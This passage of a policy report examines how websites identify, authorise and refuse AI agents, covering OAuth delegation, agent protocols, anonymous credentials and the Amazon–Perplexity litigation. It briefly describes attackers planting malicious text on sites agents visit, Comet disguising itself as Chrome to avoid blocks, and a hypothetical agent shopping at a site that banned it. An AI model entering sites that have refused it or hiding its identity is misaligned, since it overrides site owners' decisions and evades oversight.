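More detailed IDs would increase the risk. Chan and colleagues point out that leaked logs of agents' activity could help attackers find valuable targets, such as an agent that often transfers money. An attacker could also use the logs to learn which sites the agent visits regularly and plant malicious text on them.

Businesses have milder reasons to single out agents. The 2024 proposal compares IDs to cookies, the small files advertisers use to track people across sites. Companies could similarly recognise a long-running agent, learn its user's preferences from what it does, and try to steer it towards their own products. For instance, a travel site might quote higher fares to an assistant that rarely compares prices.

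The assistant's operator could test for this by comparing the page it receives with and without a signature. The test works only if the site admits the unsigned request, and even then the pages may differ for reasons unrelated to the signature. Web Bot Auth limits the danger somewhat because it identifies the service, so a site can single out the assistant's users as a group but can't identify Maria from the signature alone.

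*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted agents and limit how many requests they make, without tying any request to a specific sender. A malicious page would then have less information for targeting an agent, but a site operator investigating a bad purchase could not tell the agent's operator which sender was responsible.

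## Linking an agent to the person it acts for

A shop can use Muse's signature to identify the visiting service, but not to learn which of the service's users sent the agent or what that user asked for. A login with a shared password doesn't provide that information either.

Cloudflare's sample code for building an agent tells a model to order a pepperoni pizza for no more than $20. The limit appears only in the prompt, so a pizzeria receiving the order could not enforce it. A delegation credential lets a site check both such limits and the identity of the person who set them.

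### Delegation and impersonation

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the login standards organization OpenID Foundation, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. An agent impersonates its user when it acts under the user's identity and the site's records show only the user. Under delegation, the agent proves that the user gave it certain powers and stays identifiable as a separate party. If Maria's travel assistant booked the wrong flight, the airline's log would show under impersonation that Maria booked it, and under delegation that the assistant booked it on her authority.

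The usual way to delegate access online is OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account at another service without learning the password. The assistant sends Maria to the airline's own sign-in page, which lists what the assistant wants to do. If she logs in and agrees, the airline sends the assistant a one-time code. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to later requests. In OAuth 2.1, the version South recommends, the assistant must also prove that it began the process, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.

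Ordinary OAuth identifies the user and the "client", meaning the program that asked for access. If one travel app runs many agents, OAuth doesn't distinguish between them. A proposed on-behalf-of extension also identifies the agent. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, the app includes the agent's identifier when it sends Maria to sign in, and the consent screen names both the app and the agent. The airline's authorisation server, which issues tokens, then checks that the agent is the one she approved. The resulting token might contain the following.

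| Field | Example | What it tells the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maria's account | Whose authority the agent is using |
| Client | The travel app | Which program asked for access |
| Actor | Booking agent 8841 | Which agent is acting |
| Audience | airline.example | Where the token is valid |
| Scope | View and book flights | What Maria approved |
| Expiry | 18:00 today | When the token stops working |

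The authorisation server signs the token, so the agent can't add a permission or extend the deadline.

Engineers have submitted several proposals to the IETF for linking an agent to its user. *AI-Auth* (2026) would include the user's identity in every authorisation decision and in the audit records. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) uses existing parts of OAuth and ties each token to the program that received it, so that no other program can use a stolen copy.

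A valid token shows that a person authorised the agent, but somebody else may be giving it instructions. *Cursor Cloud Agent sessions are shared across users*, a bug report from a user of the coding tool Cursor, describes one case. One employee starts an agent, which then works in the company's other software under that employee's identity. A colleague can post a follow-up request in the same chat thread, and the agent carries it out as the first employee. According to the report, this created real entries in the company's task tracker, which had received a genuine token each time.

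### Scope, expiry and revocation

A token's scope is the set of actions it permits. OAuth scopes are usually broad labels such as "view bookings" or "change bookings", which would not stop Maria's assistant from buying a $4,000 ticket. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detail, such as one ticket to Denver for at most $400. The airline then has to write software that checks each order against those details, because the limits have no effect unless the site enforces them.

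Narrow scopes also require the user to predict what the agent will need. If Maria approves only a flight and the assistant finds that she will need a hotel, it has to ask her again. South expects that as agents multiply, people will face thousands of such requests and start approving them by reflex. Broad advance permission avoids these interruptions but gives the agent powers it may never need. Under another standard, a request describing the purchase can be sent to Maria's phone while the agent continues with other work. This helps if she is away from her computer, but she still has to read the request.

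Expiry and revocation limit how long a mistake can last. A site can often check a signed token without contacting the server that issued it, so the check is fast but may miss a cancellation. If the assistant gets a ten-minute token at 13:55 and Maria withdraws her permission at 14:00, the token could keep working until 14:05. With a token that lasts a day, the assistant could keep buying until the next afternoon. Services therefore tend to issue short-lived tokens along with a longer-lasting credential for renewing them, and they cancel that credential when the user withdraws permission.

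If an attacker has taken over an agent, cancelling one token may not be enough, because the agent may hold others. South recommends removing the agent's identity and passing the removal on to every connected system. A company can do that for its staff's agents, but a consumer's agent may have accounts with dozens of unrelated businesses, and no shared administrator could remove it from all of them.

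### Chains of sub-agents

Maria's assistant might give the hotel search to one sub-agent and the flight to another. For safety, each agent should be able to pass on only part of its own authority. Under Kumar's proposal, an agent does this by presenting its token to the authorisation server and receiving a narrower one, a process called token exchange. The assistant may search and book, but the hotel sub-agent gets a token that only lets it search. If that sub-agent creates another, the new one can't book either.

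Spending limits are harder to divide. If the assistant gives two sub-agents a copy of its $400 limit and each spends $300, neither has exceeded the limit in its token, but Maria has paid $600. The assistant could give each of them $200, but then neither could buy a $250 ticket even if the other had spent nothing. To let them share the full $400, somebody has to keep a running total that every seller checks before accepting an order.

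This is feasible inside a single company, where all the systems trust the same authorisation server. South concludes that existing standards work well there but fall short when agents cross between organisations, act long after the user gave the instruction, or serve several people at once. A chain from Maria's assistant to a hotel-search company to a hotel crosses two organisational boundaries. The hotel would need to verify that each link had the right to delegate to the next, and the paper finds no clear mechanism for keeping permissions narrow along the whole chain.

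These controls govern requests to an API, so an agent that logs in to the ordinary website with Maria's password avoids them altogether.

### An open standard for personal agents

Poppy, formally the Personal Agent Protocol, is meant to put both kinds of access under one set of permissions. Sierra and Meta lead the project, and Walmart, Shopify and Stripe were among the first partners. Its premise is that sites must now either block an agent or let it do whatever its user can. With Poppy, a hotel could allow any agent to search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and require the user's approval for a booking.

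A participating company publishes a file at a standard address on its website. The file tells agents how to sign in and which permissions they can request. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026) reproduces an example from version 1.0 in which the company labels permission to see orders as changing nothing and permission to modify them as irreversible. Users normally sign in on the company's own page. If the agent then browses the website, its browser proves which session it belongs to, so the company can apply the same permissions to each page.

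Under the protocol, a company may still let the agent sign in with the user's email address and password. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software for the first draft that keeps these details from the AI model. The software also gives each company a different identifier for the same user, so companies can't match their records by comparing identifiers.

The partners announced the project on 6 October 2026 and version 1.0 on 13 November, by which time more than 100 companies had signed up as design partners. Sierra said that every shop on Shopify's platform publishes the file automatically and that Muse looks for it on every site. But when Park checked three Shopify shops and the banking company Mercury on 17 November, all four were publishing version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 could not have used.

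What agents can do also varies. At Mercury, they can check balances and request transfers, which go through only if they pass the account's approval rules. At Turkish Airlines, they can look up fares and retrieve a booking using the reference number and surname. Purchasing inside the chat is still in development.

Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), another shopping standard, also uses OAuth to connect an agent to a customer's account. UCP's *identity linking* (2026) gives the agent access to the customer's loyalty benefits, saved addresses and past orders. A shop can still serve an agent that has not linked an account, for example when the agent is only checking a price and the shop has little reason to identify the customer.

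### Proof that the user agreed to pay

Payments need stronger evidence, because somebody has to bear the loss when a customer disputes an order. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that agent purchases need human authorisation and limits that others can verify cryptographically. He heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops such standards.

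Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records consent in signed documents called mandates. A shopper who is present approves the exact basket and price. If the shopper will be away, they sign conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for at most $200 in total, and the agent may buy when an offer meets those conditions. The seller and the payment company can check the signature and keep the mandate as evidence.

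A mandate for an exact basket would settle many disputes. If the shopper approved one black kettle and the agent ordered three, the shop can see the mismatch before it ships anything. A mandate that sets conditions in advance leaves more room for dispute. If it specifies only the number of seats and a maximum price, two seats behind a pillar for $190 could satisfy it, though the shopper may feel that no sensible person would have bought them.

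Poppy does not yet offer this. Dina (2026) reports in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Poppy's first version left out payments, and Park lists signed approvals and payments tied to an approval as future work. The software Charles describes has a related feature for important actions, in which the company proposes an action, the user approves that exact version, and the agent confirms it. Stripe and Shopify have also joined the Trusted Agent Protocol, a rival run by Visa. A shop may end up supporting several standards, and its fraud team would have to learn what counts as proof under each.

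### Cloudflare's proposals

All of these standards need the agent's operator to take part. Cloudflare's position paper of 5 November 2026 covers what a site can do when a user reaches it through an agent on a remote computer. Its central rule, the Intermediation Principle, is that the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation", as Rijo quotes it. Under this rule, a customer banned for fraud should stay banned when an agent shops for them, and a loyal customer should still get the usual discount.

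Sites used to be able to simply block intermediaries such as VPNs, which hide a visitor's network address, and ask people to switch them off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents, though it doesn't say when that will happen or what share of traffic comes from agents now. A site that can't reasonably block agents must then decide how far to trust them without direct information about their users.

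The paper sets out a four-level scale of user identity and announces a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies, including the IETF. Cloudflare had not named the coalition's members when Rijo reported on it three days later, so it was unclear whether the companies running the largest agents had joined.

Sites can already use a Hashed User ID to act against a single account behind a shared agent. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) explains that the company generates these identifiers on its own network and uses them to investigate and block account abuse. Hashing turns an input, such as a username, into a code that is always the same for that input and is hard to reverse. Investigators can therefore follow one account's activity without handling the name behind it. However, anyone who can run the same calculation on a list of likely usernames can look for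 matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this for anyone without the key.

The identifier refers to an account at the site, so it can work even if the agent's operator signs nothing. It does not help with visitors who read without logging in.

### Twenty fraudsters among 200,000 users

Suppose an agent service brings 200,000 users to a shop, and 20 of them commit fraud. The shop earns $36 a year from each honest user. Each of the 20 steals $400 every two weeks until the shop stops them, so the shop loses 20 × $400 × 26 = $208,000 a year if it does nothing.

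Blocking the whole service would cost the shop the profit from 199,980 honest users, or about $7.2 million a year. If half of them came back and shopped by hand, the loss would still be $3.6 million, many times what the fraud costs.

If the shop can recognise each account, it can block 20 hashed identifiers instead. If it detects the fraud after two weeks, it will have lost $8,000, but it will prevent the other $200,000 in losses and keep all of its honest customers. This assumes it has picked the right 20 accounts. Evidence such as a disputed payment can be misleading, so the shop would need a way for customers to appeal.

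The saving disappears if the fraudsters open new accounts, because each new username produces a new hash that the shop has no record against. If all 20 people return every two weeks, the annual loss is $208,000 again, even though the shop has blocked 520 identifiers. Agents can make this worse by working in parallel. If each fraudster runs 100 accounts at once, the loss reaches $20.8 million a year, and blocking the whole service looks cheap by comparison, at least if the fraudsters have no other way in.

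The shop can make returning harder by blocking something that costs more to replace.

| What the shop blocks | Honest users it turns away | What a fraudster needs to return |
|---|---|---|
| The whole agent service | 199,980 | Another agent, or an ordinary browser |
| 20 accounts at the shop | None | A new account at the shop |
| 20 customers of the agent service | None | A new account with the agent service |
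| 20 payment cards | None, unless the cards were stolen | Another card |

A shop needs the operator's help to block individual customers of the agent service. Under Poppy, for example, Muse could give the shop an identifier that stays the same for as long as the customer keeps their Muse account. A blocked customer then couldn't get around the block by opening a second account at the shop. But if anybody can create a Muse account in a minute with a new email address, the fraudster can get a new identifier just as quickly. The operator could demand a phone number, a payment card or a passport, each of which is harder to replace than the last but reveals more about every honest user.

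### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare describes this conflict as having to choose two of three properties. A system is decentralised if no central body decides who may take part, anonymous if sites don't learn who visitors are, and accountable if someone who misbehaves can't escape the consequences by starting again.

The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can come back under a new name, as the 20 fraudsters do. Logging in with an account from another company is decentralised and accountable, but the visitor has to register and the other company learns which sites they use. Cloudflare thinks that a system both anonymous and accountable would probably need rules and somebody to enforce them. It knows of no widely used system in which the same party is both anonymous and accountable. The nearest precedent is the certificate system for encrypted websites,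 in which browser makers can stop trusting an issuer that breaks the rules. That system holds websites to account, but no similar system exists for their visitors.

Cloudflare offers this as a description of existing systems and doesn't prove that all three can't coexist. It says it aims to get close to all three, because it regards decentralisation as essential and wants visitors to have privacy while sites can limit abuse.

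A company that runs agents on its own computers can see every site they visit for a user. Using a separate identifier at each shop prevents the shops from linking their records of the user, but it doesn't hide any of that activity from an operator such as Meta. A user who wanted privacy from the operator would need a different agent, probably one that runs on their own device.

### How anonymous credentials work

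An anonymous credential lets someone prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. Privacy Pass tokens are one kind, and Cloudflare handles billions of them a day. An attester checks the visitor, an issuer that trusts the attester signs a token, and the site decides which issuers to accept.

An issuer could record each token it signs and later work out who spent it. One way to prevent this is a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number it can't see. In an example with small numbers, the issuer publishes 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret.

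1. The visitor's software picks the token 9 and a random number, 2. It computes 9 × 2³ = 72, divides by 55 and sends the issuer the remainder, 17.
2. The issuer raises 17 to its secret power, 27, divides by 55 and returns the remainder, 8.
3. The visitor's software divides 8 by its random number, 2, and gets 4. This is the signature.
4. The site receives the token 9 and the signature 4. It computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 55. This matches the token, so the signature is valid.

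The issuer has seen only 17 and 8, and the site only 9 and 4. A different token combined with a different random number could also have produced 17, so the issuer can't tell from its records which token it signed. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can work out the secret from a number as small as 55.

Each of these tokens works once, so a busy agent would have to keep fetching more. Cloudflare is helping to develop two alternatives. With an Anonymous Rate-Limit Credential, an agent contacts the issuer once and can then make a fixed number of requests to a site, and the site can't link those requests to each other. If the limit is 100, the 101st request must repeat a code from an earlier one, and the site can refuse it. Anonymous Credit Tokens work more like a prepaid balance, which the site can renew after each visit. An agent can use them to show it has a good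 history with a service without revealing which past visits were its own.

These methods suit a news site that wants to stop any one agent from fetching 10,000 articles. They would do less to stop the 20 fraudsters, because the shop may learn of a stolen card only weeks after the purchase and can't trace the token. Most orders also require a card number and a delivery address, so the buyer is hardly anonymous anyway.

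Rate limits have the same weakness as hashed identifiers if one person can collect many credentials. With 50 credentials, an agent limited to 100 requests on each can make 5,000. The issuer has to restrict how many it gives each person, either by recognising people or by requiring something scarce, such as a phone number. The issuer may therefore learn a lot about the visitor even though the site learns less.

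The cryptography hides only the link between tokens. A site may still recognise a visitor by network address, cookies, login or the timing of requests. Because a site can't trace a bad visitor back to a particular check, it can't easily tell an issuer that its checks are poor. Cloudflare acknowledges that this makes it hard for new issuers to earn trust. Sites may accept only a few large issuers, which would undo some of the decentralisation.

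### From optional proof to condition of entry

Cloudflare warns that, besides proof of an approved device, sites could demand proof of an Apple or Google account, which would exclude people on less common platforms. Nobody would have to reveal their name, but anyone without the required account would be shut out. An agent that a hobbyist runs at home might fail such a test even if it had never made excessive requests.

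Cloudflare replies that sites already restrict access, often by studying a visitor's browser and connection without the visitor seeing it. A request for proof is at least visible, and a browser or agent can refuse it for the user. This is a fair point about privacy, but it helps less with exclusion, since a user who refuses may lose access to the site.

Cloudflare proposes testing any new method by asking whether anyone, anywhere, could still build their own device and browser, choose any operating system and reach the web. It thinks development should stop if proof from approved device makers becomes the only signal that works, but it does not identify anyone with the power to stop it. Each site chooses which proofs to accept, and a shop losing $20.8 million a year to fraud would have a strong reason to accept only the strictest.

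## Whether a site has the legal right to refuse an agent

A site that demands proof from visiting agents must be free to turn away those that have none. Under Premise 3, site operators have this right, but the law treats three kinds of refusal differently: blocking an agent by technical means, forbidding it in the site's terms or in a letter, and asking a court to enforce the ban against the company that makes the agent. In the US, sites can usually block and forbid agents, but Amazon has so far failed to get a lasting court order against an agent's maker.

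### Blocking without a court

A site operator can install a filter without a court's permission. It owns or rents the servers, and no general rule of US law requires it to answer every request, though some industries have specific duties to give access, such as those under open banking rules.

Courts have occasionally stopped a site from refusing access. In 2017 a federal judge in California ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ Labs, a company that copied public profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. hiQ argued that the block interfered with its customer contracts. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2022, but the order was temporary and covered only public pages, so it does little to help an agent enter a password-protected account.

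The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 2026 lifted an order against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to admit any agent. Amazon blocked Muse a few weeks later.

### Terms and letters

Terms of service are a contract between a site and its users. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Amazon blocked Muse, it told shoppers in a notice that the agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. US courts usually enforce terms that a person has accepted by clicking a button, but they are less willing to enforce terms that sit behind a link at the foot of a page. An agent that shops in a customer's account is therefore easier to forbid by contract than one that reads public pages.

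A contract can also bind a company that itself accepted the terms. hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit on hacking law, but the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

European law can also permit such terms. PR Aviation, a Dutch price-comparison service, collected flight data from Ryanair's website after accepting terms that prohibited automated extraction for commercial purposes. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that the database directive did not prevent Ryanair from imposing such limits by contract, even if neither copyright nor the special EU database right protected the data. Whether a particular term is valid still depends on national contract law.

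If the company that makes an agent never accepted the site's terms, the site needs a claim other than breach of contract, such as that the company induced customers to break their own agreements with the site. Ropes & Gray also mention unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, such as a server. The California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that a trespass claim of this kind requires some harm to the computer system. A single agent that opens pages at about the speed of a person would rarely cause such harm.

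### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not enter the Amazon store. Comet's agent shopped there anyway. Amazon wanted Perplexity to label the agent's web requests, which would have let Amazon identify and block the agent, but Perplexity declined. Amazon alleged in its complaint that Comet sent the same browser label as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

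Amazon tried to keep Perplexity's Assistant out with technical blocks and a letter sent on 31 October 2025, but neither worked, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). In November, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon compared Perplexity to a trespasser who uses "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called the legal threat bullying.

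The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but a victim can also sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, that it lacked authorisation or exceeded it, that it obtained information from a protected computer as a result, and that the losses came to at least $5,000 within a year. Nearly every computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

### The March injunction and its precedent

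On 9 March 2026 the district judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's store and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there. The judge reasoned that customers could not authorise the Assistant on Amazon's behalf, even in their own accounts.

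That reasoning came from the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a site that combined people's accounts from several social networks. Facebook users gave it their login details, and it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop, but Power Ventures continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users shared their passwords willingly, and that continuing after such a letter violates the CFAA.

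Amazon's case looked much the same. It had a customer's consent on one side, a clear refusal on the other, and a company that went ahead. (Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since found itself in the position of Power Ventures, with an agent that other sites refuse.)

Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect, on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

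### Who entered Amazon's computers

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, which Rijo (2026) describes in detail in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, and the customer can ask the Assistant to find a product such as a kettle.

1. The customer's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
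2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which link to click.
4. The customer's browser carries out the instruction and requests the next page from Amazon.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's servers directly. The judges applied the Supreme Court's definition from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which accessing a computer means entering it or part of it. Perplexity received pictures of Amazon's pages and sent instructions, but it was the customer's machine that entered Amazon's servers. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the customer had used it to access Amazon.

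Calling the Assistant a tool leaves open whose tool it is, since both Perplexity and the customer direct it and the CFAA applies to companies as well as individuals. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might instead be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters, Stockopedia reports. The court rejected that view because of the route the requests took. The route is a clear basis for a rule, but it is weak evidence of who decided what to click.

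The judges also had to explain why *Power Ventures* did not apply. That decision focused on authorisation and assumed, with little analysis, that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. Power Ventures' own systems had also caused the messages on Facebook without going through a user's machine. In a later case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a district court refused to hold a company liable for a browser extension that passively collected data already sent to the extension's users. The Ninth Circuit found the Assistant more active than the extension, but similar in that neither maker's servers communicated with the site.

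The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended this.

Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason, although that law also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed. The court held that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. This part of the ruling is harder to accept, because Perplexity's instructions determine which pages the browser opens, so Perplexity arguably causes the access.

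On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What the ruling left undecided

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two hacking laws with the evidence it had presented. The case went back to the district court, where Amazon can add evidence and other claims. The ruling binds federal courts in nine western states, and appeals courts elsewhere may disagree.

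The court found that Perplexity did not access Amazon, so it did not need to decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation. *Power Ventures* therefore remains law for a company that enters a site itself. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court also left open whether Amazon had shown the required $5,000 in losses. Amazon had met that requirement in the district court, and a large site can often meet it because the cost of responding to an intrusion counts. Two engineers who each spend 40 hours on the response at $75 an hour cost $6,000. A small site that notices the agent but does nothing in response may have no case.

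The judges declined to say whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law. They noted in a footnote that Amazon could still use its terms of service to regulate what its users do.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin reports that Amazon also uses the complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon could prove that those servers contacted its store directly, the ruling would lose its factual basis.

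The footnote about terms of service creates a risk for customers, because if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, the customer is also the one who breaks its terms. In McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users, even under the CFAA. *Van Buren* would give them a defence. The Supreme Court held in that case that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not violated the CFAA, because he was allowed to use the database and had only misused it. Amazon's customers are likewise allowed into their own accounts. A shop would also gain little from suing people who want to buy from it, so it is more likely to close their accounts or threaten to.

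### An agent that shops while its user sleeps

Suppose Maria tells a cloud agent at 11 p.m. to buy everything her family needs for a camping trip, and goes to bed. At 3 a.m. the agent logs in to a shop with her stored password, checks her old orders to see what she already owns, and spends $310. The shop's terms prohibit agents, and a month earlier the shop sent the agent's operator a letter telling it to stay out.

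| | Comet's Assistant | Maria's overnight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Computer that contacts the shop | The customer's | The agent operator's |
| Who chose the shop | The customer | The agent |
| Who chose the products | The Assistant, from the customer's request | The agent, from a vague goal |
| Customer during the visit | At the computer, able to stop it | Asleep |

The shop has a much stronger claim than Amazon had. Perplexity was protected because the customer's computer requested the pages, but here the operator's machine requests them. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that an agent carries more risk if it doesn't use the customer's computer as a relay, or if the company has more control over it. If a court found that the operator had accessed the shop, *Power Ventures* would apply, and Maria's consent would not help the operator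 once it had received the letter.

The operator could reply that it only rents Maria a computer in a data centre. Goldman's comments point to a copyright case that supports this. Cablevision recorded television programmes for customers on its own equipment, and an appeals court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Maria also pressed a button, but she chose neither the shop nor anything in the basket, whereas a Cablevision customer chose the programme. The vaguer her instruction, the less of the visit can be attributed to her.

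The CFAA also requires the access to be intentional. At the June hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. Maria may not have known that the agent would visit this shop. Without the letter, the operator might not have known either, and a court could find that nobody intended the visit. But the operator knew of the ban from the letter and could have programmed the agent to avoid the shop, which makes this defence difficult.

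The shop may see almost no difference between the two visits, because the agent opens the same pages and places the same order. Yet the operator might avoid liability by moving the browser from its data centre to Maria's laptop. The agent's requests would then arrive over her home connection, which would also make it harder to detect, so the CFAA would be least useful against the agents that are hardest for sites to detect.

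### Amazon's case for security and EFF's for user choice

Amazon argues that it has a right to know and control who enters its private servers. In its letter, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping the data secure. It added that an agent that hides its identity interferes with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. For example, a shop that sees a strange series of purchases needs to know whether they were made by a thief or a customer's software.

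In its letter, Amazon also complained that Comet worsened the shopping experience by not offering to add products to an existing delivery. The Ninth Circuit gave that complaint little weight. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant for a poor experience, since they had chosen to use it. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of a cybersecurity threat limited. The data collection that Perplexity's terms allow is a reason for concern, but it isn't evidence that anyone has misused the data. The argument about disclosure is stronger because it doesn't depend on Perplexity being careless. Even a well-made agent can be taken over, and if that happens, a shop that doesn't know it is dealing with an agent will look for the wrong cause.

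The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, supported Perplexity in court, along with Mozilla and others. EFF argues that people use the Assistant as they use a browser, and that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully developers of tools that give people new ways to use websites. The threat of a suit under a hacking law may be enough to make a small developer abandon a product. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that a broad reading of the law would discourage journalism and research that depend on automated tools.

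These are good reasons to keep the CFAA narrow, but they don't show that a site must admit every agent its customers choose. EFF accepts that Amazon might have other claims against Perplexity. EFF's comparison with a browser also fits Comet, which a customer uses at a screen, better than it fits an agent that shops overnight from a data centre.

Goldman sees no easy answer. He writes that server operators need the power to refuse access to fend off attacks, but that they will claim more power than they need. If every site could turn its preferences into legal barriers, people would have to check whether they were allowed to visit each one. But Amazon had stated its refusal clearly, and he asks why the law should not support it. A rule that enforced only specific refusals sent directly to the agent's operator would meet part of his concern, because nobody could break it by accident, but it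 would not stop a site from refusing for bad reasons.

### Statute, property and contract

Airspace and road authorities get their power from statutes, which apply to people whether or not they have agreed to them. The pilot whose drone hit the firefighting plane over Los Angeles went to prison even though he had no contract with the Federal Aviation Administration. Statutes also limit the authorities' power. For example, an Australian council can refuse a heavy truck only on certain grounds and must give written reasons.

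A website's power to refuse an agent comes from owning or renting its servers and from its contracts with users. The operator has more freedom to refuse than a council has, because it normally needs no particular reason and can change its terms whenever it likes. But it has less power to enforce a refusal, because its terms bind only those who accept them and it has to bring and pay for its own lawsuit.

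Hacking laws partly close that gap by letting the state penalise those who ignore a site's refusal. If a breach of any site's terms counted as unauthorised access, each site operator could in effect write criminal law for its own visitors. The Ninth Circuit avoided that result for Comet's users, but its ruling left Amazon to rely mostly on its filters and contracts.

Congress could pass a law defining when a site may refuse an agent and who is responsible for the agent's conduct, wherever its browser runs. Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act of 2026, which would set up a federal framework for consumer agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

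## Where the comparison with airspace and roads holds

The argument for gatekeeping holds only if a practice developed for drones and cars carries over to websites. Drone traffic management has six main functions, and each has at least a rough counterpart on the web. Most are incomplete, but a website can withdraw permission more effectively than an aviation authority can.

### Six functions and their web counterparts

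| Function | For drones | On a website | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A public record of who is responsible | A record of who answers for an agent | Several private lists and proposals | A register that most sites accept and somebody checks |
| Identification | Remote ID broadcast | Signed web requests | Signatures from some large operators | Any duty to sign |
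| Plan approval | Permission for a block of space and time | Permission for stated actions within limits | Login standards that support it, at some sites | A shared way to describe actions |
| Conflict avoidance | Comparing flight plans | Rate limits, queues and stock control | Common within each site | Little, since agents on different sites rarely get in each other's way |
| Conformance monitoring | Comparing the drone's position with its plan | Comparing an agent's actions with its permission | Monitoring for suspicious behaviour | An approved plan to compare the behaviour with |
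| Withdrawal of permission | A message that the drone operator must obey | Cancelling a token or closing an account | Common | A reliable way to warn other sites |

Agent registration has too many competing schemes. On 7 April 2026 the domain company GoDaddy announced a partnership with Cloudflare on agent identity, and a month later it became a founding partner in a separate consortium of more than 30 companies, according to webhosting.today (2026). The internet draft *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a federation of registries that would tie each agent's identity to hardware. Dyson, in *A critical and timely question*, prefers one designated registry, built on the domain name system, that would impose rules on public-facing agents much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does on public companies.

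Each agent in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, has a descriptive card like those in the proposed Web Bot Auth registries, but Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for the card. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach 2026) suggests stronger registration that includes a surety bond, which is money pledged against a breach. An operator can replace a web address for about $10. A $5,000 bond would give the operator something to lose from the first day, though a hobbyist might not be able to afford one.

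*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the closest equivalent to plan approval, a file called agent-permissions.json that is modelled on robots.txt. Each rule in the file allows or forbids an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, on a specified part of the page, sometimes with a condition. One sample rule lets an agent click a "Post" button up to 10 times an hour, and another requires human confirmation before the agent follows a link. The agent's browser can check the file before each click and block anything the file forbids.

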